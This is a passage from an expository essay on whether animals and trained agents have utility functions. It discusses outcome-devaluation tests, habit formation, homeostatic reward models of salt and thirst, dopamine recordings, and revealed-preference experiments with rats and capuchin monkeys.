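Dickinson and Pérez therefore set a stricter test, in which an action meets the belief criterion only if devaluing an outcome affects the action *because of* the connection between the two. Robert Rescorla's experiments, which Balleine and colleagues describe, come close to meeting it. Hungry rats learned to use a lever and a chain, one for pellets and the other for sugar water. After one of these foods had made them ill, they cut down on the action that had earned it, even though neither action now produced anything. Rats that had come to dislike the box would have cut down on both actions.

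A rat might still avoid the lever only because it reminds the rat of pellets, as the signal reminded the pigeon of food. An experimenter can rule this out with a single lever that earns one food when the rat pushes it left and another when the rat pushes it right. Both actions involve the same object, so only what the rat knows about the actions can explain why it pushes one way more than the other.

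A rat that passes such tests has a utility function in the goal sense, at least for the foods involved. However, the tests show only that the rat wants one food less than it did before, or less than the other food. They do not measure how much less, or show whether the rat's preferences among many foods and gambles are consistent.

### When longer training produces a habit

A rat that passes the devaluation test after moderate training may fail it after more training and keep pressing for a pellet it would refuse to eat. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with discovering this and says that a long series of studies replicated it. Psychologists call this kind of pressing a habit. Dickinson and Pérez think that the habitual and goal-directed systems work in parallel and that their effects add up, so a rat's pressing may come partly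 from each.

The amount of training matters less than this account suggests. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that rats with continuous access to a lever can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. But rats that could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone had not formed a habit after about 1,054 rewarded presses, because they still pressed less when the pellet was devalued. These rats earned a pellet in only about half of the tones. When Bouton and his colleagues let other rats earn one in every tone, those rats did form a habit.

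Bouton suggests that an animal stops paying attention to what it is doing once the reward becomes predictable. This doesn't explain every case, because rats formed a habit whether or not the reward was certain when the cue was the lever sliding into the box. He also reports that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make a habitual action goal-directed again. If so, the rat still knew what the lever produced while pressing it out of habit.

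Other results fit the standard pattern less well. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had had at least 100 training sessions still worked less for alcohol when they had just had some, though individual rats varied. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* found almost the reverse of the usual order. Rats with two or eight training sessions ignored devaluation, while rats with sixteen responded to it.

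The effect has been hardest to reproduce in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues reported that people with three days of practice kept pressing a key for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people with one day of practice cut down. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits through extra practice. Two used Tricomi's task. In another, students learned to press foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists, and the experimenters then disconnected the shock to one wrist. Students who had practised 33 times with each signal showed no stronger habit of pressing the useless pedal than those who had practised twice.

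Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many people who seem to press out of habit in these experiments still want the snack. They may plan to eat it later, or think that earning more counts as doing well. The researchers therefore used money instead, and devalued one of two outcomes by making participants lose money when they earned it. They trained 107 students for either one or three days. The length of training made no difference, and most students stopped working for the devalued outcome. Students who had misunderstood the change were more likely to look habitual.

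In *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, Eder and Dignath (2019) reviewed experiments on actions prompted by cues. They likewise found that weak devaluation of the outcome, such as letting people eat their fill, left these actions unchanged, but strong devaluation greatly reduced them. So before concluding that a person or a rat doesn't care that an outcome has lost value, the experimenter has to check how much value it has lost.

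### Stored values and planned values

Reinforcement learning can explain why one learner would respond to devaluation and another wouldn't. In the three-room corridor from earlier, the reward is 10 at the exit and 2 in the cupboard, and the discount factor is 0.9. A model-free agent has learned from experience that going forward from the first room is worth 8.1. A model-based agent has instead learned what each action leads to and how large the reward at the exit is, and it calculates the 8.1 when it has to choose.

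Now suppose the exit starts to cost 10 instead. An engineer puts each agent directly into the last room several times and lets it walk out, so that it learns about the cost. The agents then start again in the first room:

| | Value of going forward | Value of the cupboard | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free agent | 8.1, as before | 2 | Forward |
| Model-based agent | 0.9 × 0.9 × (−10) = −8.1 | 2 | Cupboard |

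The model-free agent has learned that the last room is bad, but this changes its estimate of the first room only if it walks the corridor again. The model-based agent can use the new information at once. Many researchers therefore identify habits with model-free learning and goal-directed actions with model-based planning. On this reading, an animal acting from habit still compares stored values, but only an animal that plans might have a utility function in the goal sense.

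*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) tested the idea on 90 people online. The participants repeatedly chose between two pictures. Each picture led to its own "coin box" 70% of the time and to the other picture's box the rest of the time, and a box sometimes contained a coin. Suppose a participant chooses picture A, ends up at B's box, and finds a coin there. A model-free learner would choose A again, because that choice led to a coin. A planner would switch to B, because B is more likely to lead to that box.

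The participants played this game for gold and silver coins. Gillan and colleagues then told them that the container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour were worthless. Each choice still cost one cent. Participants who had behaved more like planners were better at stopping play for the worthless coins while still playing for the others. But participants' reliance on model-free learning did not predict whether they stopped playing for the worthless coins. The experiment therefore supports the link between planning and goal-directed action better than the link between model-free learning and habit.

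### Habits that may contain no values

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in *Habits without Values*, reject the second link. They propose that a habit grows stronger simply because the animal repeats the action. In a simple version of this idea, h is the strength of a dog's habit of sitting when it hears "sit". Each time the dog sits, h moves part of the way towards 1:

h ← h + α(1 − h)

When the dog does something else, h moves towards 0. Reward doesn't appear in the rule. A biscuit matters at first because it gets the dog to sit, but after that each sit strengthens the habit. Miller and colleagues' model reproduces the finding that habits don't respond to devaluation or contingency degradation. It also explains why people and animals tend to repeat their earlier choices even when this brings no benefit. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues add that many psychologists have long thought that habits form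 through repetition, whether or not a reward follows.

Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, tested habits in people by varying how often they made a response separately from how much the response was worth. Making a response more often produced a stronger habit, and habit strength was largely unrelated to standard measures based on value.

*Hierarchical Action Control* objects that habits can be parts of a larger action that does depend on its outcome. It cites an experiment in which rats learned two sequences of actions for different foods. After one food was devalued, the rats performed the individual actions no less often, so these looked like habits, but the rats performed the sequence for that food less often. A driver can likewise change gear without thinking about it and still choose where to go. This is a good reason not to call a rat's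 whole behaviour habitual after measuring only how it presses one lever, but it does not explain how the individual actions work.

If Miller and colleagues are right, a dog that sits purely from habit does not have a utility function for sitting in either the computed sense or the goal sense. It is even further from having one than the simulated dog that learned by policy gradient, because rewards at least changed that dog's single weight.

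### Planners that look like creatures of habit

The devaluation test can also make an agent that only plans seem to have formed a habit, as Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023) show in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*. Their agent sorts its experiences into separate situations and learns what happens in each, so a devaluation it learns about in one situation may not change its choices in another. A person who falls ill after eating oysters on holiday, but still orders them at a restaurant they have trusted for years, may be doing something similar.

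After earning hundreds of good pellets by pressing a lever, an agent of this kind can treat the bad pellets as belonging to some other situation, and so press the lever because it expects a good pellet. As with rats, this happens after long training and depends on the surroundings. The agent also refuses the food when offered it in a separate test. Experimenters normally use such a test to confirm that devaluation has worked, so they would wrongly conclude that the agent was pressing out of habit.

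Passing a well-controlled devaluation test is stronger evidence than failing one. If a rat presses the lever less after the food is devalued, it must somehow have connected the lever with the food's new value. A rat that keeps pressing may lack that connection, or it may still expect to get something it wants.

### Giving the test to a trained network

Some trained networks are certain to fail. Let x be everything a network receives as input and θ its weights, so that it takes action a with probability π(a | x, θ). An engineer makes two copies of the network and, for one of them, changes the reward for the outcome from +1 to −1. In the unrewarded test, both copies have the same weights and receive the same input, so the difference between them is

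π(a | x, θ) − π(a | x, θ) = 0

The copies behave alike no matter how the engineer trained them, because neither was exposed to the change. Letting them learn during the test would not help. Both would get zero reward whatever they did, so their weights would change in the same way on average.

This proof shows less about wanting than it might seem to. Adams and Dickinson's rats had information about the pellets' worth because they had eaten them and fallen ill. A network with fixed weights and no information about the outcome's worth is more like a rat that doesn't know its pellets have been poisoned, and nobody would expect that rat to stop pressing the lever. A fair test has to give the network this information. Experimenters can give it to a language model in words, for instance by changing what the model believes about its grader.

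Once the network has the information, however, it may pass the test without representing food or its worth. Suppose a red lamp is on during training whenever food is harmful. The network can learn two separate responses, approaching food when the lamp is off and avoiding it when the lamp is on. The test is informative only if the network has to combine facts that never appeared together in training, as the rats had to.

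A network with a memory might be able to do this even if its training was model-free, meaning that the training algorithm didn't build or use a model of the world. The trained network might still have developed something like a model, and could then use what happened earlier in an episode to plan what to do next.

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for signs of such planning. They trained networks with memory in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 × 96 squares where an agent has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. The agent sees only the squares around it and its own levels of health, food, water and energy. The reward formula gives it 0.5 per step if all four levels are above half, and 0.2 less for each level below half. Food is scattered in patches that run low as the agent eats, so it has to leave and come back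 later.

The researchers then froze the weights and put the agents in landscapes they had never seen. An agent typically began by looping out from its starting point in different directions, as some foraging insects do. Once it had covered much of the landscape, it mostly travelled directly between patches it had already found. It preferred patches it had visited recently and where it had seen more food, and tended to avoid those where it had met more predators. Agents without a memory did much worse.

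Simmons-Edler and colleagues could also predict the agent's future position from the activity inside its network, better than chance, for 50 to 100 steps ahead, which they took as a sign of planning. They had not trained the network to predict the future, but they had given it an extra task during training, to output its current position relative to where it started. When they removed that task and trained the agents on reward alone, they could no longer predict future position from the network's activity, and the agents did worse in large landscapes.

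We can sometimes predict where an agent will be even if it hasn't decided to go there. Anyone who knows a tram's position and direction can predict where it will be in five minutes, but the tram has no plan. An agent that follows regular routes could also be predictable without planning. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in a later account with the same title, acknowledge that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent plans its route to food, or instead decides moment by moment or follows a simple rule.

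The agents' sensitivity to their own needs also doesn't show whether they act for the sake of the outcome. Hunger and thirst were inputs throughout training, so an agent could have learned a separate response to each level, like the network with the red lamp. A devaluation test would need two kinds of food in different patches. After the agent had found both, one kind would make it ill somewhere far from any patch. If the agent then stopped travelling to the remembered patches of that food but still went to the others, it would have done much the same as Rescorla's rats. It would probably need earlier training in landscapes where other foods sometimes turned bad, since a new network, unlike a newborn rat, can't already learn from being ill.

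## How hunger, thirst and salt need change what an animal wants

Devaluation experiments change what a rat wants by making a food unpleasant, but bodily needs change what animals want all the time, without anything happening to the food. A dog that has just drunk its fill walks past a bowl of water it would have run to an hour earlier. Such changes in how pleasant something is are called *alliesthesia*. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives the examples of food in hunger, warmth in the cold, and seawater, which tastes good to an animal short of sodium. If a utility function gives each outcome a single number, it is unclear what number water should get, because its value to the animal changes with thirst.

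The dog may have learned from experience that water is good only when it is thirsty, but an experiment with salt shows that animals can also respond to a need they have never had before.

### The salt lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, squirted salt water into rats' mouths through an implanted tube. The water was three times as salty as seawater, and rats will not normally drink it. Before each squirt, a metal lever came out of the wall and a sound played. A lever on the opposite wall and a different sound came before squirts of sugar water, and nothing followed a third lever. Pressing the levers had no effect.

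After at least 50 pairings of each lever with its liquid, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

One night, Robinson and Berridge injected the twelve rats with two drugs that mimic the effects of a severe sodium shortage, which the rats had never experienced. The next day the levers came out again, but no liquid followed. The rats went straight to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They had not tasted the salt water since the injections, so every memory they had of it was unpleasant.

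The rats treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not just made them excitable or fond of levers in general. Robinson and Berridge then paired the salt lever with salt water again. The rats now mostly reacted to the salt water as they would to a pleasant taste, but tasting it did not make the lever more attractive. Five days later, when their sodium was back to normal, they partly returned to avoiding the salt lever, although they had not tasted such strong salt water since the test.

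The experiment shows that a signal can become attractive without any new experience of what it signals. It does not show that the rats acted in order to get salt. Nibbling the lever had never produced any, and Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, think the rats would probably have kept nibbling even if it had lost them sugar or brought more of the nasty salt. That would make them like the pigeon that kept pecking at a signal for food when pecking cancelled the food.

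### Why past rewards are not enough

A learner that stores only past reward can't do this. Suppose each salty squirt gives a reward of −1, so that after 50 squirts the rat's value for the lever is about −1. That value changes only when the rat gets another squirt, so after the injections this rat would still avoid the lever until it had tasted the salt again several times.

Multiplying the stored value by the strength of the need would make it more negative, since −1 × 3 = −3. If the rat instead stored a separate value for each combination of lever and bodily state, it would ignore the salt lever. It has never seen that lever while short of salt, so the value for that combination would still be at its starting point of 0.

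*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* proposes a formula that does fit. In the version that Robinson and Berridge use, a factor κ (kappa) represents the state of the body, and the brain adds the logarithm of κ to the learned reward. In the state the rat was trained in, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so nothing changes. If the logarithm rises to 3, the lever's value goes from −1 to 2. Dayan and Berridge accept that the formula describes the change but doesn't explain how the brain produces it. The formula also doesn't explain why the value of the salt lever changed and the values of the other two did not. For that to happen, the rat must have learned that the lever meant salt, not just something bad.

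So the learner needs to remember what the lever predicts and be able to value that outcome in a bodily state it has never been in. *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, the essay that started Byrnes's exchange with Yudkowsky, argues that a program that knows about reward only from the rewards it has received would fail at the second part, even if it plans ahead. Byrnes's example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game. A program that can apply the true reward function to imagined outcomes, like DeepMind's AlphaZero, could succeed. Byrnes doubts that rats work this way, because their reward depends on hormones, pain receptors and millions of neurons, and a brain could hardly run all of that on an imagined situation.

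### When a rat has to taste first

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes describes one by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then tested them when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain.

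Another group got free sugar water and pellets while thirsty before the training began. In the test, these rats pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. Psychologists call this incentive learning, because the rats apparently had to drink sugar water while thirsty to learn that it is especially good then. One follow-up found that rats didn't need this experience when the sugar water was weaker. Dickinson and Balleine suggest this is because weak sugar water tastes like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty.

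To explain why the salt rats did not need to taste first, Byrnes proposes that the brain makes two kinds of prediction. The first is a general estimate of how well things are going, which it learns from experience. The second consists of specific predictions of bodily events, such as an imminent taste of salt. Inherited circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem receive the specific predictions and also monitor the body. One such circuit could in effect contain the rule "if short of salt and about to taste salt, be attracted", which would work the first time the animal needed it.

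On this account, the specific predictions fade quickly when there is a delay or an extra step before the outcome, while the general estimate extends to much earlier events. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the squirt came as soon as the lever withdrew. The thirsty rats would have had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and push open a flap before they could drink.

The flap provides some of the best evidence for this. In one of Balleine's experiments, rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing the lever for food when they were full, but did not open the flap to get it. Rats that had trained while full pressed slowly when they were hungry, but often opened the flap. So the rats' current hunger immediately affected whether they opened the flap, but not how they pressed the lever. The smell of food behind the flap might explain this difference, but Byrnes reports that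 a later, more careful experiment also found that incentive learning mattered more for actions further from the food.

He also discusses an experiment by Dickinson and colleagues in which rats had access to salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, the lever opened the salt door and the other door opened by itself. For the rest, it was the other way round. The experimenters then made the rats short of salt and tested them with the doors shut and the lever disconnected. Both groups pressed equally often, and rats that had tasted more salt water during training pressed more. The need for salt evidently made them press, whether or not pressing had ever produced salt. An observer who saw only the first group would probably have concluded that the rats were pressing to get salt.

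Dayan and Berridge discuss a different explanation by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues. In an unfamiliar bodily state, a rat's planning system may already estimate the drink's value correctly, but with too much uncertainty to guide behavior. The rat then acts on habit until tasting the drink removes the uncertainty. A signal like the salt lever may leave less uncertainty, because the rat does not also have to estimate what its own action will do.

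The evidence does not yet settle the matter. The two main experiments differ in the delay, in whether the rat had to act, and in whether it needed salt or water. Byrnes thinks the last difference probably doesn't explain the results, since rats working for salt have also failed to adjust. He also admits that the salt rats might have once been slightly short of salt and noticed that salty bits of feed tasted good, in which case the need was not entirely new. Researchers could test the role of delay by leaving a gap of several seconds between each lever and its squirt. If Byrnes is right, the gap should make the salt lever much less attractive when it first appears in the new state. The rats' response to the sugar lever would show how much the gap weakens learning in general.

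### Reward as progress towards a set point

None of this explains how much a need should change the value of a food. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the fact that a body has to keep quantities such as temperature, water and sodium close to certain levels, called set points. They define the animal's drive, D, as the distance between its current state, H, and the set point. If an outcome changes the state by K, its reward is the reduction in drive:

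r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose the set point for sodium is 10 and drive is the squared distance from it. The same dose of 3 units then gives these rewards:

| Sodium level before | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | −9 |

The first dose is worth three times as much as the second, and the third is a punishment. Large doses can also overshoot. At level 4, a dose of 6 is worth 36, but a dose of 12 raises the level to 16 and is worth nothing.

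One unmet need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. Suppose drive is the straight-line distance from the set point. A rat that is 3 units short of food and has no other need gets a reward of 3 from a meal that makes up the shortage. If the rat is also 4 units short of water, the same meal reduces its distance from the set point from 5 to 4, so the reward is only 1. Keramati and Gutkin use this effect to explain, for example, why hunger reduces an animal's interest in sex.

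They also prove that an agent that maximises its discounted reward keeps its total discounted drive as low as possible. The proof requires a discount factor below 1, because without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. A rat that goes from level 4 to 7 and then to 10 gets 27 + 9 = 36. A rat that first drops to 1 and returns to 4 gets −45 + 45 + 27 + 9, which is also 36, even though it came closer to dying. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards total 35.1 on the direct route and about 23.9 on the detour.

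This reward is therefore harder to exploit than the praise people gave the simulated dogs, which they could collect by walking in circles. A rat that lets its sodium fall from 10 to 7 to enjoy eating salt loses 9 units of reward and then gains 9. Because the later gain is discounted, the rat ends up slightly worse off.

An animal's reward usually arrives before digestion has changed its body, so Keramati and Gutkin assume that animals estimate a food's effect from its taste. This assumption could explain why saccharin is rewarding although it has no calories. It also fits an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach. But animals can also learn from the later effects of a drink. *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* reports that mice quickly came to prefer one fluid to another solely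 because it rehydrated them better. They did not learn this preference if the experimenters silenced certain dopamine neurons after the mice drank.

An action can also be rewarding even when it moves the body away from its set point. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a bonus to its reward that doesn't depend on need. With a bonus of 12, the dose at level 10 is worth 3 instead of −9, so the agent keeps eating beyond its set point.

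The formula explains the salt lever only if the agent also predicts that salt is coming and calculates the reward from its current level. An agent that received 50 doses of salt at level 10, each worth −9, and stored only that value would still avoid the lever when its level fell to 4.

### A separate value for each need

Beren Millidge and colleagues' model, *Reward bases*, avoids that calculation. The agent learns several values for each situation, one for each kind of reward, such as food or fluid. Its current needs determine how much each value counts. In a simple version with salt and sugar, the total is

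V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂

where V₁ is the amount of salt to expect, V₂ is the amount of sugar, and the weights w₁ and w₂ depend on the body. For the salt lever, V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 0. If a shortage changes the weight on salt from −1 to 2, the lever's value changes from −1 to 2 at once. The sugar lever keeps its value, and the third lever stays at 0.

This agent does not plan or picture the salt. It has a utility function in the computed sense, since it compares values it has worked out, but the change in its behaviour is not evidence that it has one in the goal sense. Something must still set the right weight for a need the agent has never had. In a rat, that would presumably be an inherited circuit.

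The model explains incentive learning less well. In the model, thirst should raise the weight on fluid, so the rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar water should have favoured that lever immediately, but they did not. Perhaps separate values of this kind affect how animals respond to signals more than how they choose actions.

Recordings give some support to Millidge and colleagues' view, because some dopamine neurons responded most to signals of food and others to signals of fluid.

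### Dopamine and the body's balance

If reward depends on need, the brain's response to the same drink should reverse when the animal's need reverses. *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system* (Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) tested this in mice that licked a spout for single drops of water or salt water. When the mice were thirsty, they kept licking for water but stopped as soon as they tasted strong salt. Their dopamine neurons became more active after water, but after salt the activity rose briefly and then fell below its usual level.

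The researchers then gave the same mice water but no sodium, and the pattern reversed. Salt now raised dopamine activity and water lowered it. When they made the mice thirsty again, the original pattern returned. A version of Keramati and Gutkin's model with two set points, one for water and one for sodium, reproduced the main features of the licking and dopamine responses.

The mice had practised licking for salt water for at least three days while short of sodium, so this was not a test of a first encounter. University of Osaka's *The brain decides what tastes good according to the body status* (2025) describes the dopamine neurons as calculating the value of each drink, but the recordings show only that the neurons' activity changes with that value. Ozawa and colleagues acknowledge that the activity may partly reflect how vigorously the mice lick.

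Hunger has similar effects. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) let rats eat their fill of one of two foods. The rats' dopamine responses to that food fell, then returned to normal when they were hungry again.

The change may be more abrupt than the squared-distance formula implies. Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch*, gave salt-depleted rats repeated infusions of salt water. In the rats that got enough, dopamine responses dropped sharply just before behaviour changed. The drop came only after the rats had received about as much sodium as such rats usually lose. That timing fits a set point, but the formula predicts a steady decline with each dose.

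It is also uncertain whether dopamine drives the appetite for salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* likewise found that dopamine responses to salt depended on the animal's sodium level. Yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main areas that receive dopamine, did not change the animals' appetite for salt.

### Adding the body to the utility function

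Robinson and Berridge also gave their rats free access to a weaker salt solution on the night after the test. The rats drank about 21 ml, compared with under 3 ml normally. No fixed utility function over drinks can fit both amounts, because it would have to give the same solution a higher value on one night than on another. A utility function over drinks *and* bodily states can fit both. It ranks a large drink of salt water above a small one when the rat is short of sodium, and below it otherwise. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* uses a utility function of this kind, with salt as an example.

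An experimenter can measure or control the rat's sodium level before it chooses, so redescribing the outcomes this way gives testable predictions. One is that the rat will lose interest in salt once its sodium is restored.

Another option is to treat the resulting sodium level as the outcome. With u(level) = −(10 − level)², a dose of 3 raises utility by 27 at level 4 and lowers it by 9 at level 10. The rat's desire for salt changes while its preference for a level of 10 stays the same, much as someone who likes a room at 20 degrees turns the heating on in winter and off in summer. The experiments show only that the rat is attracted to salt and to signals of salt, not that it has any idea of its sodium level or wants to change it.

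Choices made within one bodily state can't show how utilities compare between states. If we multiplied all of a thirsty rat's utilities by ten and left the sated rat's alone, we would predict the same choices in each state. Keramati and Gutkin make a stronger claim, because their formula puts every state on one scale. To test that claim, an experimenter has to find cases where the animal trades one state against another, such as accepting some discomfort now to prevent a shortage later.

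Because of incentive learning, two equally thirsty rats may press differently for the same sugar water if only one has drunk it while thirsty. We can still give them the same utility function, but we must also assume that the other rat doesn't know how good the drink would be. It is harder to explain why a full rat works for food and then doesn't open the flap, or why the rats that sugar water had made ill cut down on only the second of two actions. A single utility function fits this behavior only if the rat's beliefs change on the way to the dispenser.

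Machine reward functions usually ignore bodily state, since most programs have no body. A chess program gets the same +1 for its thousandth win as for its first. But engineers can include internal state. Singh and colleagues included hunger and thirst, and ForageWorld includes food, water and energy. In these cases the reward function stays fixed, but the reward for eating depends on the agent's condition. A dog's inherited reward circuitry may work the same way, so changing wants do not by themselves separate animals from machines.

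The salt experiment suggests a harder test. An engineer could train a network in a world where its sodium level is always close to 10, so that every dose of salt earns about −9, then freeze its weights and set the level to 4. The reward formula would now give 27 for a dose, but an ordinary policy network doesn't use the formula to choose. Its behaviour will depend on how it generalises to a sodium level it has never encountered. Training it at many sodium levels would solve the problem, but would also give it the experience that Robinson and Berridge's rats lacked. To match the rats, the engineer could let the agent apply the reward formula to outcomes it predicts, or give it separate values for salt and other rewards, already weighted correctly for a shortage. Rats probably inherited their solution from wild ancestors, which ran short of salt much more often than laboratory rats do.

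## Whether animals choose consistently between goods and gambles

An animal's wants change with its needs, but it might still choose consistently while its needs stay the same. A single choice can't show this, because some utility function fits whichever option the animal picks. If a hungry rat picks chocolate milk over vanilla, for example, a function that scores chocolate higher fits the choice. To test for a utility function in the choice sense, economists therefore collect choices from several menus and check whether one function could produce them all.

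### Budget lines that cross

Suppose a rat gets drinks of chocolate or vanilla milk by poking its nose into one of two holes. Each drink takes two pokes and the rat has 80 pokes, so it can have any mixture of 40 drinks. The next week, an experimenter raises the requirement for chocolate to four pokes, lowers it for vanilla to one, and allows the rat 130 pokes.

If we plot chocolate against vanilla, the mixtures that use up a budget form a straight line. These two lines cross at 30 chocolate and 10 vanilla, which the rat can just afford in either week. Now suppose the rat makes these choices:

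| | What the rat buys | Cost at week 1 prices (budget 80) | Cost at week 2 prices (budget 130) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 20 chocolate, 20 vanilla | 80 | 100 |
| Week 2 | 32 chocolate, 2 vanilla | 68 | 130 |

In week 1, the rat chose 20 chocolate and 20 vanilla drinks, though it could have bought 32 chocolate and 2 vanilla and had 12 pokes left for six more drinks. If it always wants more milk, it must get more utility from 20 and 20 than from 32 and 2. But in week 2 it chose 32 and 2 when it could have bought 20 and 20 with 30 pokes to spare, so it must get more utility from 32 and 2. No utility function over amounts of milk can produce both choices.

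The argument holds only if the rat always wants more, which is a good reason to test hungry rats. The budget lines must also cross, because if one budget allowed everything the other did and more, the rat could not contradict itself in this way.

Experimenters often set the second budget so that the animal can just afford its old mixture, which economists call compensating it for the price change. If a rat bought 30 chocolate and 10 vanilla in week 1 and chocolate then becomes more expensive, its choices are inconsistent only if it buys more chocolate than before, so the test is easy to pass.

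### Rats buying milk

*Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals* (Kagel, Battalio and colleagues, 1975) found that animals bought more of a good when its price fell and less when its price rose. However, large price changes for essential goods severely disrupted their behaviour. *Demand curves for animal consumers* (Kagel, Battalio and colleagues, 1981) found that animals bought less of a good when its price rose, whether or not the experimenters compensated them for the higher price. When the price of one essential good rose, the animals also bought less of the other essential good. When the price of an inessential good rose, they bought either more of the other good or the same amount as before.

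The milk prices above come from an experiment by Hu, van Wingerden and colleagues (2021), in *Anterior Cingulate Cortex Lesions Abolish Budget Effects on Effort-Based Decision-Making*. They damaged the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in weighing effort against reward, in 12 rats. Another nine rats had a sham operation that left the region intact. After a period with equal prices, chocolate went up to four pokes and vanilla down to one. In one condition the rats still had 80 pokes, and in another each rat had enough to buy its own earlier mixture. By the last two of six daily sessions, chocolate made up this share of their drinks:

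| | Equal prices, 80 pokes | New prices, 80 pokes | New prices, compensated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham operation | 66% | 21% | 34% |
| Damaged region | 60% | 36% | 27% |

If the rats spent their whole budgets, the sham group went from about 26 chocolate drinks to 20 after the compensated price change, and the damaged group went from about 24 to 17. On average, both groups bought less of the good that had become more expensive, as consistent choice requires.

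The damage did change what the rats chose. The sham rats cut back on chocolate more when they had only 80 pokes than when the experimenters compensated them, while the damaged rats showed no significant difference between the two budgets. With 80 pokes, the sham rats got about 49 drinks per session and the damaged rats about 38. Getting fewer drinks cannot count as a mistake in a revealed-preference test, because a rat may prefer fewer drinks if more of them are chocolate.

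It is unclear how a rat could take its budget into account, since it finds out how many pokes it had only when the session ends. Hu and colleagues doubt that rats count pokes. Because the sham rats changed their purchases gradually from one session to the next but not within a session, Hu and colleagues suggest that a rat registers how satisfying a whole session was and adjusts its choices on later days. An earlier study from the same group, *Budget Constraints Affect Male Rats' Choices between Differently Priced Commodities*, suggested instead that a price difference of two pokes matters less to a rat when it is a smaller part of the budget. Either process could make a rat look as if it were planning how to use its budget.

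### Which choices have to be consistent

Experimenters can't explain a budget to an animal, so they let it choose from the same one many times, and it rarely buys exactly the same mixture each time. Allen, Dziewulski and Rehbeck (2021), in *Making sense of monkey business*, distinguish three standards that an experimenter might apply to such choices:

- Every choice: a single utility function has to fit every choice the animal makes, so one contradictory pair is enough to fail.
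- Average choice: a single utility function has to fit the average mixture that the animal takes from each budget.
- Random utility: the animal may have a different utility function on different occasions, as if its mood varied, but the chance of each mood must be the same for both budgets.

The random-utility standard leads to a simple rule for two crossing budgets. Call a purchase "inside" if the animal could have made it from the other budget and had something left over. No single utility function can select an inside purchase from both budgets, because that would be the contradiction in the milk example. Each mood can therefore account for inside purchases from one budget at most. If a is the share of inside purchases from the first budget and b the share from the second, then, leaving aside purchases exactly where the lines cross, random utility requires that

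a + b ≤ 1

An animal passes if it makes inside purchases 40% of the time from each budget, since 0.4 + 0.4 is less than 1. But if we pair every purchase it makes from one budget with every purchase it makes from the other, 16% of the pairs (0.4 × 0.4) are contradictory.

Allen and colleagues applied the standards to an experiment published in 2006 by Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos. Three capuchin monkeys traded tokens for apple slices or for another food, either gelatin cubes or grapes. At first a token bought one piece of either food. Later a token bought two apple slices or one piece of the other food, and the monkeys had fewer tokens. Two of the three monkeys failed the every-choice standard, but all three passed the other two standards.

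The monkey that passed all three, NN, also had the fewest opportunities to fail. It chose six times from one budget and ten times from the other, which makes 60 pairs of choices. The other two monkeys, AG and FL, had 264 and 154 pairs. The strictest standard becomes harder to pass as an experiment gets longer, so an animal that makes occasional mistakes will almost certainly fail it eventually.

The weaker standards have the opposite problem. Suppose a monkey tosses a coin for each token to decide which food to buy. It will get more apple when apple is cheap, simply because each apple token then buys two slices. Its averages are easy to compare with those of the real monkeys:

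| | Apple and other food, equal prices | Apple and other food, cheap apple |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-tosser with AG's tokens | 6 and 6 | 9 and 4.5 |
| AG | 6.1 and 5.9 | 9 and 4.5 |
| Coin-tosser with FL's or NN's tokens | 6 and 6 | 10 and 5 |
| FL | 5.6 and 6.4 | 13.9 and 3.1 |
| NN | 5 and 7 | 12.8 and 3.6 |

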